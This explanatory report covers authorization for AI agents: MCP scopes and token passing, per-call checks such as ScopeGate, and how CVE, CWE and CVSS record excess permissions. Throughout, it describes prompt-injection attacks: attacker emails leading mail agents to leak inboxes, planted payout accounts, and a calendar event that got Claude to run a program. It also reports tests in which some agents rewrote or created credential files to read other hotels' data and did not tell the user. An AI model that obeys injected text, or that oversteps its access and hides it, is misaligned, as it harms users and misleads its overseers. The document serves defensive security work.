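Under Model Context Protocol (2025), the November 2025 revision of the specification, a server that receives a token with too narrow a scope should refuse the request and name the scopes required. A client acting for a user should then attempt "step-up authorization", which means requesting a new token with those scopes and retrying the original request.

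If the summarising agent's software follows this procedure, the attacker's email can trigger a consent screen asking the user to let the assistant send mail. If the user agrees, the theft succeeds. The specification also lets clients handle the error in other ways, so the vendor can avoid this by never requesting permission to send mail for an agent that only summarises.

Clients can also start with too many permissions. The 2025 revision recommends that a client request only the scopes it needs, but if the server hasn't named any, the client should request every scope the server lists. The revision's rationale is that general-purpose clients usually don't know enough about a service to choose. Under the specification, the list is meant to contain only the scopes required for basic use. If a server's developer lists every scope instead, a client that follows the rules will request permissions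 it doesn't need.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision clarifies that clients should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they request additional ones. This suits long tasks that need more privileges over time. It also lets an agent that needed permission to send one reply keep that permission for the rest of the task.

### Finer grants for an agent that must send

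The answering agent needs a scope such as "send", which ordinarily covers any recipient and any text. In the IETF standard's example of the same limitation, a scope can express read access to a profile but not permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. The standard's remedy, rich authorization requests, adds a field named authorization_details where a client can describe the specific action it wants to take.

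A mail client could use that field to request permission to send one message to one address. If the user approved, the mail service could refuse everything else, even if a bug later caused the agent's software to skip a prompt. But the mail service would have to support such requests. The agent might also fill in the details after reading the attacker's email, and the user would then have to recognise that the requested action was the attacker's.

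Another gap is that a service may not know an agent is making the request. *RFC 8693*, another internet standard, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, addresses this by defining token exchange, which lets software trade one token for another at an authorization server. The new token can support impersonation or delegation. *OAuth Token Exchange*, an explainer from the identity company Descope, describes the difference. If the software presents only the user's token, the result is impersonation, and the new token doesn't identify the agent. If it also presents a token for the agent, the server can issue a delegation token that carries both identities.

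When a token identifies both the user and the agent, a service can apply stricter rules to the agent than to the user. In the access-request design that Vuppala describes in Biometric Update, an employee presses the assistant to grant her access to a dashboard directly because its owner is away. The assistant tries, but the application identifies the caller as the assistant and refuses, although the employee's sign-in is valid. A mail service could likewise let the user write to anyone and the assistant write only to colleagues. But it could not distinguish a message the user requested from one prompted by an attacker's email, because the assistant would send both.

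Vuppala also points out that neither standard specifies what a user may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal rather than an adopted standard, notes that existing specifications also lack a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token.

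Token exchange could help in Surapani and colleagues' invoice example, where the first agent passed a payment request to a finance agent without passing on its own read-only restriction. An authorization server could give the finance agent a token no broader than the first agent's. *Delegation Without Trust* rates the token exchange standard as only partly providing this narrowing, and finds that MCP's July 2026 revision doesn't provide it when one agent hands work to another.

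Researchers built a broker that issues a short-lived token each time one agent hands a sub-task to another. The token covers only that sub-task and works only for the agent receiving it. They simulated 2,000 handovers in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with a token limited to its sub-task.

The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their average of 1.5 reflects how small they made the sub-tasks. The simulation does show that the damage depends on the sub-task rather than on the size of the organisation's systems. But if the sub-task is answering mail, the narrowed token still has to allow sending mail.

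### MCP's rules on passing tokens

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) applies the idea of an audience to servers that offer tools. A client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. When a server calls another service, as a mail tool calls a mail service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server and must not pass on the one it received from the client.

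Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls the forbidden practice "token passthrough" and warns that the service receiving the token may trust it as if it came from the MCP server, or assume that the server has already checked it. The service's logs may also record the wrong caller, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

These rules keep a token for one service from working at another, but they don't limit what an agent does with a token at the service it was issued for. They also don't cover every server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and its requirements don't apply to local servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output. Under the 2025 revision, those servers should take their credentials from the environment they run in.

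Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed authentication and authorization in Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that the specification also doesn't cover how a server authenticates to the services behind it. A server could therefore require a read-only token from the agent and then call the mail service with an administrator's key. Like Hardy's compiler, it would have authority that its caller lacked, and only its own code would prevent the caller from using that authority.

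### The proxy fault that MCP calls a confused deputy

MCP's security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a particular fault in proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to one outside service. The outside service knows the proxy by a single fixed client ID, whichever client is using it. The proxy also lets new clients register themselves. The attack then works as follows:

1. The user connects through the proxy and approves its access to the outside service. That service stores a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval.
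2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control for the reply.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for the new client. When the user clicks it, the outside service sees the proxy's familiar ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy receives the approval and sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the proxy as the user.

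The user approved one client and the proxy gave access to another. To prevent this, the proxy must ask the user to approve each client separately before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, list the scopes it requests and show the address that will receive the code. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecates the form of self-registration used in this attack, but some proxies remain exposed.

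This is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because the proxy uses access granted by the user to serve someone the user never approved. But it involves no language model or excess scope, and separate consent for each client would not protect the mail agent. A reporter who tells an MCP vendor that its agent is a "confused deputy" should say which fault they mean, or the vendor may check its consent pages and find nothing wrong.

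### Offering a tool is not authorising a call

The mail agent's software has more information than the mail service, so it can check details that no token covers. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes two controls that developers often treat as one. Capability gating limits which tools an agent can use, while per-call authorization determines whether it may make a specific call with given values for a given user and session. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue for authorizing each call when it is made instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

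In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three systems for building agents to see whether each one checks the values in a model's tool call by default before carrying it out. To count, the check had to follow fixed rules and refuse the call if anything went wrong. All three systems limited which tools the model could call, but none had such a check by default.

LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check that its arguments have the right form, and run it. Developers can add human approval, but it isn't on by default, and the callbacks for observing a call can't stop it.

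LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the values the model supplied. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and doesn't treat the request as a security event.

The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe's payment service. It lets a developer list the permitted actions and use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, its public code forwards the amount, customer and other values the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks.

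A format check can't detect a payment to an attacker, because the attacker's account number is as well formed as a merchant's. A tool that accepts any valid account number therefore lets the model choose who gets the money.

*Delegation Without Trust* supports the finding with a partly different set of frameworks. It ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorization in any of them. None of the three is presented as an authorization system. Mellafe Zuvic likewise describes the audited defaults as design choices that leave the integrator responsible for the check, and does not claim that any of them deserves a CVE.

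### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a program that examines each call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs. No model takes part in the decision. In the main example, an agent can change the account that receives a merchant's payouts. The operator's policy allows only acct_MERCHANT_001, but text planted by an attacker leads the model to propose acct_ATTACKER_999. ScopeGate applies these rules in order:

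1. The policy must list the tool. It lists the payout tool, so the call continues. ScopeGate would refuse an unlisted tool or a misspelled name.
2. Every restricted value must be on its list of allowed values. The attacker's account is not, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling. A refund tool would face this test.
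4. If the policy requires it, an action with outside effects must have an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeat of the same request. The key has to come from a trusted source and not from the model.
5. ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every test that applies. Any error in the process counts as a refusal.

LangChain's default code ran the same call and changed the account in a mock payment system, but the account did not change with ScopeGate in place.

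Mellafe Zuvic then made 48 fixed attempts to get around the rules, using tricks such as invisible characters in an account number, altered tool names and unusual amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. In a second test, a language model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test of ten legitimate calls, ScopeGate refused none.

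These results mainly test whether the code works as written. A list of allowed accounts excludes every other account, whatever text persuaded the model, so a correct program should score zero. The fixed attempts were still useful because they exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. A simple test for whether NaN exceeds a ceiling returns false, so the amount passed the check.

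The ten legitimate calls are weaker evidence. The check refused none of them, but if they were a random sample of ordinary calls, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. An integrator would want a much larger test, since a check that often blocks real payments will soon be turned off. One independent researcher designed the attacks, the policy and the program, and all the payments were simulated.

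The main advantage is that the result doesn't depend on the model. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion test of 27 models, 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Two of the cheaper models attempted the payout in all ten trials with a simulated payment service, and ScopeGate refused every attempt. An integrator could switch to a cheaper model without making this particular theft easier.

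### Removing the choice from the tool

ScopeGate lets the model name an account and then checks the name. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) propose a tool that takes no such name from the model. They work on software that many hotels share, where each hotel is a "tenant" whose data must stay separate. A conventional tool takes a hotel's ID, checks that the user is allowed to see that hotel, and returns its reservations.

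That check works well until a user is entitled to see several hotels. If E(p) is the set of hotels that user p may see, then an attacker who controls the agent can reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t) for all t in E(p),

meaning the records of every hotel on the user's list, even if the user is working on only one. Baig and colleagues remove the ID from the tool. The agent can ask for reservations, and the server determines the hotel from a signed credential that the model can't alter.

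The researchers tested three versions of the tool with agents whose user could see records for three hotels but was working on one. In the most revealing trials, the agent received an ordinary-sounding request for another hotel's figures to use in a comparison. The researchers counted any record from another hotel as a leak.

| Version | Trials | Observed attempts to read another hotel's data | Leaked because the tool accepted another hotel's ID | Leaked through a changed credential |
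|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel ID, checked against the user's list | 41 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| No hotel ID | 56 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Hotel ID, plus an instruction not to read other hotels' data | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first version served every attempt because the user was entitled to all three hotels. The 15 trials without an attempt all involved GPT-5.6 models, which declined the request. Claude Opus 5 complied in all 18 of its trials with the first version and in none of its 18 with the added instruction, so the instruction made a difference. But the researchers didn't test the instruction on the Gemini and older GPT models, which were more compliant with injected text elsewhere in the study. The tool without a hotel ID accepted no calls that named another hotel in its 111 trials, some of which included injected text.

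In 12 of those trials, agents got the data anyway by changing the credential and running the tool again. The test kept the credential in an ordinary file, and some agents had command-line access. Seven agents overwrote the file, five created a new one, and none told the user. Eleven were Gemini and one was an older GPT model. The production system uses a signed token instead, and it rejected all seven requests the researchers tried with missing, altered or otherwise invalid credentials. An integrator who removes the ID from a tool also has to keep the credential out of the agent's reach.

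The design resembles Hardy's capabilities, under which typing the billing file's name would have had no effect. Here the model can't supply a name at all. Baig and colleagues argue that passing a capability isn't enough for a language model, since it may confuse instructions with data and choose the wrong capability. That objection is fair if the agent holds capabilities for several hotels, but it doesn't apply if the agent holds only one.

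The experiment sets a stricter standard than the researchers' formal goal, which only requires the agent to stay within the user's full list of hotels. The conventional tool already meets that goal if its check works. Their design also lets an earlier tool call select one of the user's hotels when a task requires it, which restores some of the choice that the experiment took from the agent. To confine the agent to one hotel, something outside the model has to fix that hotel for the session.

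Model Context Protocol guidance takes a similar approach to handles, such as a shopping-cart number that a tool receives as an ordinary value. A server must not accept a handle as proof of who is calling, and should tie it to the user identified in the verified token. Close's unguessable picture addresses instead gave permission to anyone who knew them. That would be risky with an agent, because a model that follows an attacker's text might reveal the address.

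The mail agent could have a reply tool that takes a message number and text but no recipient, and replies only to the sender of that message. The attacker could then no longer have the inbox sent to an arbitrary address, but could still ask for its contents in a reply to their own message. To prevent that, the vendor could start a fresh session for each reply and let the agent read only the conversation it is replying to. The agent would then have no other mail to reveal, but it also couldn't use an earlier conversation to answer a question.

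### What still gets through

Payouts are an easy case for an allowlist because a merchant knows its own accounts. The people who write to a user are harder to list in advance. A fixed list would stop the answering agent from replying to a new customer, and a list that adds everyone who writes in would include the attacker. No one can list every acceptable reply either, so the harmful part of the message may be in a value that the policy leaves unrestricted.

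A series of calls can also do harm that none of them does alone. Suppose a policy permits refunds of up to €100 to an approved customer. An agent could issue 50 such refunds, each with its own idempotency key, and ScopeGate's published procedure would allow them all because it keeps no running total. In the mail theft, too, the agent may read private mail and may send a reply, and the damage comes from putting the private mail into the reply. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on the combined effect of permitted calls as one of two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization, along with enforcement while the agent is running.

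Somebody also has to write the policy and keep it accurate. When Baig and colleagues automatically checked their hand-written list of database tables, they found three errors, one of which had caused the system to return deleted records. They also found that a query could restrict reservations to the right hotel and still pull guests' details from another hotel, because the restriction didn't extend to a second table. In one relationship between tables, 15.72% of the records crossed from one hotel to another. An integrator who checks only the obvious value in a call can miss this kind of leak.

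Checks in the agent's software can be bypassed when a service offers only coarse permissions. If a mail service has a single "send" scope, the integrator can check recipients in the agent's software, but the token still permits mail to anyone, so software that reaches the service by another route can avoid the check. Baig and colleagues describe the same weakness in their production system, which filters records in the application because changing the production database needs separate approval. Any code that connects to the database without going through the filter can read every hotel's records. They tested a stronger version on a local copy, where the database itself blocks such connections from accessing the underlying tables. For mail, only the service can provide the equivalent, by issuing tokens that limit the recipients.

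## Can CVE, CWE and CVSS record an excess permission?

Someone who finds an excess permission may want a public record of it, so that other customers can learn whether their version has the problem. In such a record, CVE gives the vulnerability a number, CWE names the type of weakness that caused it, and CVSS scores its severity from 0 to 10.

CWE has an entry that describes an excess permission almost exactly. An excess permission can get its own CVE number, but only under conditions that many agents won't meet. CVSS doesn't measure whether a permission was needed, so an excess permission usually raises the score of some other flaw instead.

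### What counts as a vulnerability

Numbering authorities assign CVE numbers, and many of them are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. Under these rules, a product has a vulnerability if someone can exploit a weakness in it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A vulnerability, by this definition, also lets someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

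A weakness that nobody can exploit therefore gets no CVE number. Someone reporting a mail assistant's unneeded permission to send email has to show what an attacker would gain from it. The word "implicit" helps the reporter, though, because customers reasonably expect a policy against forwarding their inbox to strangers, even if few vendors publish one.

Under the CVE rules, numbering authorities must not decide whether to assign a CVE ID based only on the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. A vendor therefore can't refuse an ID just because its assistant runs on the vendor's own servers. But authorities should not assign IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which rules out an agent that a company built only for its own staff.

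The authority whose remit best fits the product, often the vendor, gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE number to a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is still private and the authority finds no vulnerability, the reporter has to use the programme's dispute process.

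### Defaults and intended behaviour

An excess permission is often a default, because the product requests full access unless somebody changes the setting. The August 2026 revision expanded the guidance on defaults. Authorities should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, including those that cause undocumented or surprising security behaviour and those that allow direct exploitation. They may decide otherwise if a default is consistently well documented and widely known. They should not treat an authorised user's well-documented change to a default as a vulnerability.

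Suppose a vendor promises only summaries on a mail assistant's product page, but the assistant's default token also lets it send mail. A reporter can call that default surprising. The vendor may reply that the consent screen listed the permission, but the exception requires a default to be both well documented and widely known, and one line on a consent screen doesn't make it widely known. If the product offered a read-only token and the integrator chose the broader one, the vendor has the stronger case under the rules.

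The CVE rules contain no general exemption for intended behaviour. Even if a vendor truthfully says that the send function worked as designed, the authority must still judge whether the design allows someone to violate a security policy. The CVE Program warns that decisions about defaults may lead to more disputes than others.

A separate rule affects reports that attribute a flaw to the model following instructions in an email. Under this rule, being able to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A report is therefore weak if it shows only that an email got past an injection filter. It would be stronger if it also showed what the agent did next, or that the filter stops almost nothing. Wu and colleagues' tests of general-purpose defences might support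 this last claim.

### One entry or three?

CVE numbering authorities should give separate numbers to vulnerabilities that are "independently fixable". According to the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older document, a bug meets this test if a code change could fix it without fixing the other reported bugs. The vendor doesn't have to release the fixes separately. A common sign that bugs are independently fixable is that they affect different versions of the product.

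On a literal reading, the mail agent has three independently fixable flaws. The vendor could make the model more resistant to instructions in emails, replace the token with a read-only one, or add a recipient check. Each fix would leave the other two flaws in place.

But under the current rules, interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability should count as one vulnerability. The rules give the example of a program that writes past the end of a block of memory only when an earlier calculation overflows. A programmer could often fix either step, but the program has only one vulnerability. The mail theft likewise happened only because the agent obeyed the email and had permission to send mail, and the check was missing.

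*The CVE program's new rules*, by the security company Semgrep, criticized an earlier version of the rules for defining "independently fixable" too vaguely. The mail agent example supports that complaint. A workable test is whether each flaw would still harm security if the vendor repaired the others. A malicious email that the model obeys can corrupt a summary even if the agent can't send anything. Someone who steals the token can use the permission to send even if the model ignores every malicious email. The missing recipient check matters only while the agent can send email.

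The number of entries then depends on the facts of the case:

| Assumption | Likely entries |
|---|---|
| The authority treats the email, the permission and the missing check as interdependent conditions of one theft | One |
| The authority can't tell whether the flaws are independently fixable | One |
| A product sold for summaries can send by default, and malicious emails can corrupt summaries even without that permission | Two, for the permission and the prompt injection |
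| The same product also advertises a recipient check that doesn't work and needs its own patch | Three |
| The integrator chose a broad, well-documented token although the product's default was read-only | None for the permission, and perhaps one for the way the agent handles email |
| The user asked the agent to answer mail, and the documentation says it sends | None for the permission, and perhaps one for the injection and missing check together |

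A single theft would most likely get one CVE entry. If an authority can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning a number. If it can't decide whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign only one number.

At least one similar theft is recorded in a single published entry, CVE-2024-3303. It covers a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection. GCVE, a European vulnerability database, lists the entry in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

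Counting also gets harder when the same problem affects several products. Products that share the vulnerable code must share a CVE ID, and otherwise each should have its own. A further rule covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functions. Suppose ten mail assistants request full access from the same mail service. If the service offers a read-only permission, the assistants have a secure way to connect, so each one known to be vulnerable gets its own ID. If the service offers only full access and there is no secure way to use it, the rules require a single ID for all ten.

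### Which CWE entry fits

The US non-profit MITRE maintains CWE. Five of its entries are plausible labels for the mail agent:

| CWE entry | What it requires | Closest flaw in the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| 441, unintended proxy or intermediary | The product forwards a request without adequately preserving its original source, so the product appears to have made it | The agent makes the attacker's request look like its own |
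| 250, execution with unnecessary privileges | The product performs an operation with more privilege than the minimum required | The summarising agent can send mail |
| 862, missing authorization | The product makes no authorization check when someone attempts an action | Nothing checks the recipient |
| 863, incorrect authorization | The product makes a check but gets the answer wrong | None as described, but it would fit a recipient check that approved the attacker |
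| 1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting | The product builds prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model telling that input from the developer's directives | The model obeys the email |

**CWE-441** describes the confused deputy and, like Hardy's original idea, doesn't require an excess permission. The table's wording follows MITRE D3FEND's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, which predates an October 2026 revision. The entry covers any "request, message, or directive" from an upstream component, which is broad enough to include an email. According to Cybersecurity Help's *CWE-441*, proxies usually have a legitimate purpose, so forwarding becomes a weakness when the software's privileges or access differ from the requester's.

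CWE-250 is the natural label for an excess permission. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term for it, and GCVE's *CWE 250* traces the term to OWASP's 2025 list. CWE-250 and OWASP's category aren't equivalent, because OWASP's also covers excessive autonomy.

The entry's definition gives some support to both sides of the dispute over separate records, because under it unnecessary privilege can create new weaknesses or amplify the consequences of others. GCVE's copy also classes it as "primary", meaning that the weakness can exist independently of any other. Some vendors already record unnecessary privilege separately in conventional software. For example, CVE-2026-21424 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes unnecessary privileges in Dell's PowerScale OneFS storage software and lists the affected versions. In August 2026, GCVE's *Execution with Unnecessary Privileges*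 listed 665 vulnerabilities citing CWE-250. The list includes GitHub advisories as well as CVE records, so some may be duplicates.

**CWE-862** (missing authorization) fits Quarkslab's medical assistant better than it fits the mail theft, because the assistant's original tool made no authorization check, while the mail service did check the token. A reporter who cites CWE-862 for the mail theft therefore has to specify that the missing check belonged in the agent's software and concerned the recipient or the user's task. The entry is at least familiar to vendors, since it ranked fourth on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, according to SecurityWeek.

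CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output, may be a better label for the missing check. It applies when a product fails to ensure that a model's output follows the intended security policy. The mail agent's software failed in this way when it passed on the model's request to send private mail to a stranger.

**CWE-1427** is the prompt injection entry, but it may not be the right label for the mail agent. MITRE's *CWE-1427* warns that another entry might be needed if the main problem is building prompts from third-party sources the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", but it doesn't name one. In August 2026, the warning still appeared in the copy in *Common Weakness Enumeration* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre.

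People apply the CWE label for prompt injection to indirect cases and failed checks anyway. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists CVE-2026-18733, a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools in which prompt injection could bypass the consent check on a tool that runs shell commands. The flaw has its own CVE number but is classified as prompt injection, so someone counting failed consent checks by CWE label would miss it.

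The labels can also be wrong. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a flaw in Johnson Controls software that lets an attacker's file load in place of the real one. The flaw has no apparent connection to language models, and its CWE-1427 label may be a typing error for CWE-427, which covers such flaws.

A CVE record may list several types or causes, so one entry for the mail theft could cite CWE-1427 for the obeyed email, CWE-250 for the permission and CWE-1426 for the missing check. This would record the excess permission without a second CVE number, but readers might not know which of the three the vendor had fixed.

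### MITRE's changes for AI

MITRE revised its treatment of AI twice in 2026. One revision, published in April, was *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a guide to 17 CWE entries. It includes CWE-250, CWE-862, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 but not CWE-441 or CWE-863. The guide is only for finding entries, so people can still label a vulnerability with CWE-441 or CWE-863.

The guide states that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses, because much recent research has concentrated on the attacks. It adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. This is a reason for a report to name the permission or the missing check rather than describe only the malicious email.

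The second revision, CWE 5.0, came out on 28 October 2026. MITRE rewrote the description of CWE-441 and removed "Confused Deputy" from its title. MITRE also removed similar nicknames from other titles, including "Path Traversal" from CWE-22, so the new title is poor evidence that it has changed its view of confused deputies. The new description is still worth checking before citing CWE-441.

CWE-356 is now called "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action", which sounds like a good match for an agent that sends mail without asking the user. For a mail service whose only send permission covers every recipient, the title of CWE-1220, "Insufficient Granularity of Access Control", is a closer match than any of the five entries in the table.

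MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) also announced support for AI-specific stages of development and a way to mark two entries as overlapping. MITRE calls overlaps uncommon, but the mail agent fits several entries. OWASP now maps the risks in its 2026 list to CWE.

### Scoring the theft

CVSS 3.1 describes a vulnerability with a string of values called a vector. A reasonable vector for the mail theft is:

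AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N

The attack works over a network (AV:N), has low complexity (AC:L) and requires no privileges (PR:N), but the user must ask for a summary (UI:R). The harm stays within one security authority (S:U). The impact on confidentiality is high (C:H), and there is no impact on integrity (I:N) or availability (A:N).

The formula turns the first four values into an exploitability score:

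8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

For the impact score, a high impact is worth 0.56, a low one 0.22 and none 0:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

With a high impact on confidentiality alone, the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding the exploitability score of 2.835 gives 6.430, which CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, 6.5.

If the token also lets the attacker rewrite any message in the mailbox, the impact on integrity is high too. The impact score becomes 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.177. Adding 2.835 gives 8.012, which rounds up to 8.1.

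The same malicious email can therefore receive very different scores depending on the agent's permissions:

| What the email can achieve | C | I | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distort the summary, with no way to get mail out | None | Low | None | 4.3 |
| Steal private mail | High | None | None | 6.5 |
| Steal mail and rewrite messages | High | High | None | 8.1 |
| Steal mail, rewrite messages and make the mailbox unusable | High | High | High | 8.8 |

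The exploitability score is 2.835 in every row because the attacker sends an email and the user asks for a summary each time. The extra permissions change only the impact, so an excess permission tends to appear in CVSS as greater impact from another flaw. If an attacker had no way to use the permission, all three impacts would be "none" and the score would be 0.

The score also doesn't show whether the permission was excessive. The same theft would score 6.5 whether it used an answering agent, which needs to send mail, or a summarising agent, which doesn't. A reporter can use the difference between 4.3 and 6.5 to show that removing the permission would reduce the damage, but has to prove by other means that the task didn't need it.

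Assessors can reasonably choose different values. If the agent summarised new mail automatically, the attack would need no user action and would score 7.5. An assessor who counted the unauthorised outgoing message as a small loss of integrity would raise the original 6.5 to 7.1.

### What CVSS 4.0 changes

In CVSS 3.1, the S (scope) value records whether the harm reaches something that a different security authority controls. The right value for the mail agent is debatable. If the vendor sells the agent and the mailbox as one product, "unchanged" is reasonable. If the agent connects to another company's mail service, an assessor could choose "changed", which raises the score for the theft from 6.5 to 7.4. Either way, the vector has only one set of impact values to cover both systems.

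CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, drops the Scope metric and scores impacts on the vulnerable system separately from impacts on "subsequent systems", meaning other systems that the attack harms. If the assessor treats the agent as the vulnerable system and the mail service as a subsequent one, the vector can record both a slight distortion of the agent's summary and a serious loss of confidentiality in the mail service. An agent with a broader token, or with tokens for more services, could do more harm to subsequent systems.

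This better describes what an agent's permissions put at risk, but it still doesn't distinguish a needed permission from an unnecessary one. The assessor also has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. CVSS 4.0 calculates the total differently, too, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### When a permission deserves its own number

The case for a separate CVE entry is strongest when a vendor ships a default that grants more access than the documented function needs, and can patch that default separately from other flaws. For example, a vendor might sell a mail assistant only for summaries. Its model has followed instructions in emails since version 1.0. In version 2.0, the vendor switches to a general mail connector whose default token can also send mail. Version 2.1 replaces that token with a read-only one. Every advertised function still works, but malicious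 emails can still distort summaries.

The prompt injection alone doesn't determine which versions have the excess permission, and the patch for the permission doesn't fix the injection. The default conflicts with the product's documentation, and CWE-250 describes the weakness. Separate CVE numbers would also help customers. If one entry covered both problems and the vendor marked it fixed after blocking one malicious email, customers might install the update without learning that the assistant could still send their mail. The CVE rules let an authority assign a new number when an incomplete fix leaves a product insecure, but they don't require it.

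Some real products come close to this example. In the MiniScope comparison, the ChatGPT Gmail connector requested more access than its advertised functions needed. A CVE request would also have to show how an attacker could use the extra access.

The case against a separate entry for the excess permission is that an outsider gains nothing from it until something else goes wrong. In the mail theft, the agent first had to obey the email, so the authority can treat the two flaws as interdependent and assign them one CVE number. Separate entries could also make one theft look like two problems, each with a score that includes the same stolen mail.

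Giving every excess permission a CVE number would also make the useful records harder to find. In *Permissions on the Loose*, 47.7% of 789 serverless applications had more permissions than they needed, which would mean about 376 entries whether or not anyone could attack the applications. Integrators make many of these permission choices and may have no public product to list. Mellafe Zuvic found that agent frameworks leave per-call checks to the integrator and, partly for that reason, asserted no CVE.

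These objections are convincing when nobody has shown a way to exploit the permission, or when an integrator chose it. They are weaker against the default in version 2.0, which an outsider can exploit by sending an email. A flaw can also qualify for a CVE number when exploiting it depends on other conditions. The Dell vulnerability has one, even though an attacker needs high privileges and local access to use it. A reporter could strengthen the case by showing a second way to misuse the permission that doesn't involve prompt injection, such as a separate bug that exposes the token.

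Under the CVE Program's rules, social and technical changes can also turn an accepted practice into a vulnerability. One example is the change in attitudes towards protocols that send data unencrypted. Broad default permissions for agents could become a vulnerability in the same way if customers come to expect narrow ones.

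## Which reports have vendors fixed, and which have they refused?

Published cases suggest that vendors fix broken restrictions and coding errors but refuse reports that an agent used rights somebody had given it. If this hypothesis holds, the excess permission is the hardest of the mail agent's three flaws to get a vendor to accept.

The cases available to test this are a skewed sample. The people who found the flaws chose which cases to publicise, and most of them work for companies that sell security products. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how vendors respond to such reports. The closest figure comes from Wu and colleagues' disclosure of one attack technique, which 22 of 67 vendors acknowledged, but it doesn't show how many of the others refused, or why.

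Vendors also fix some flaws without disclosing them publicly. According to VibeCodeHQ, a small news site, Anthropic, GitHub and Google all accepted reports about their coding agents from a researcher named Guan, but none of them assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. GitHub first dismissed its report, which would have counted as a refusal if Guan had published then, but it reopened the report and paid a bounty the following month.

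### Two answers about Claude Desktop extensions

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. They run on the user's computer without a sandbox, the restricted environment that confines an ordinary browser extension. An extension can read any file, run commands, use stored credentials and change system settings, whatever its advertised purpose.

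In February 2026 the browser security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. In its demonstration, a user had connected Claude to a calendar and installed an extension that runs commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them. One event contained an attacker's instructions to download and run a program, and Claude followed them using the extension.

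The flaw LayerX identifies is that Claude could pass data from a low-risk source, the calendar, to a high-risk tool that runs code, and no fixed rule prevented it. LayerX argues that this should never happen unless the user has given informed consent at least once. It also emphasizes the extensions' full system rights, but its main complaint, in the terms used for the mail agent, is about a missing check.

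Anthropic declined to change anything. Its answer, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, was that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It gave these reasons:

- Anthropic designed the feature as a local development tool that works within the user's own environment.
- Users choose which MCP servers to run, and explicitly configure them and grant them permissions.
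- Those servers have access to resources on the basis of the user's own permissions.
- The attack works only if the user has intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts.
- Users should be as careful about installing MCP servers as about installing other third-party software.

LayerX and Anthropic mostly agree on what happened. LayerX stresses that no confirmation prompt appeared, and Anthropic replies that the user must have allowed the tool to run without one. They disagree about whether that permission covers a command from somebody else's calendar event.

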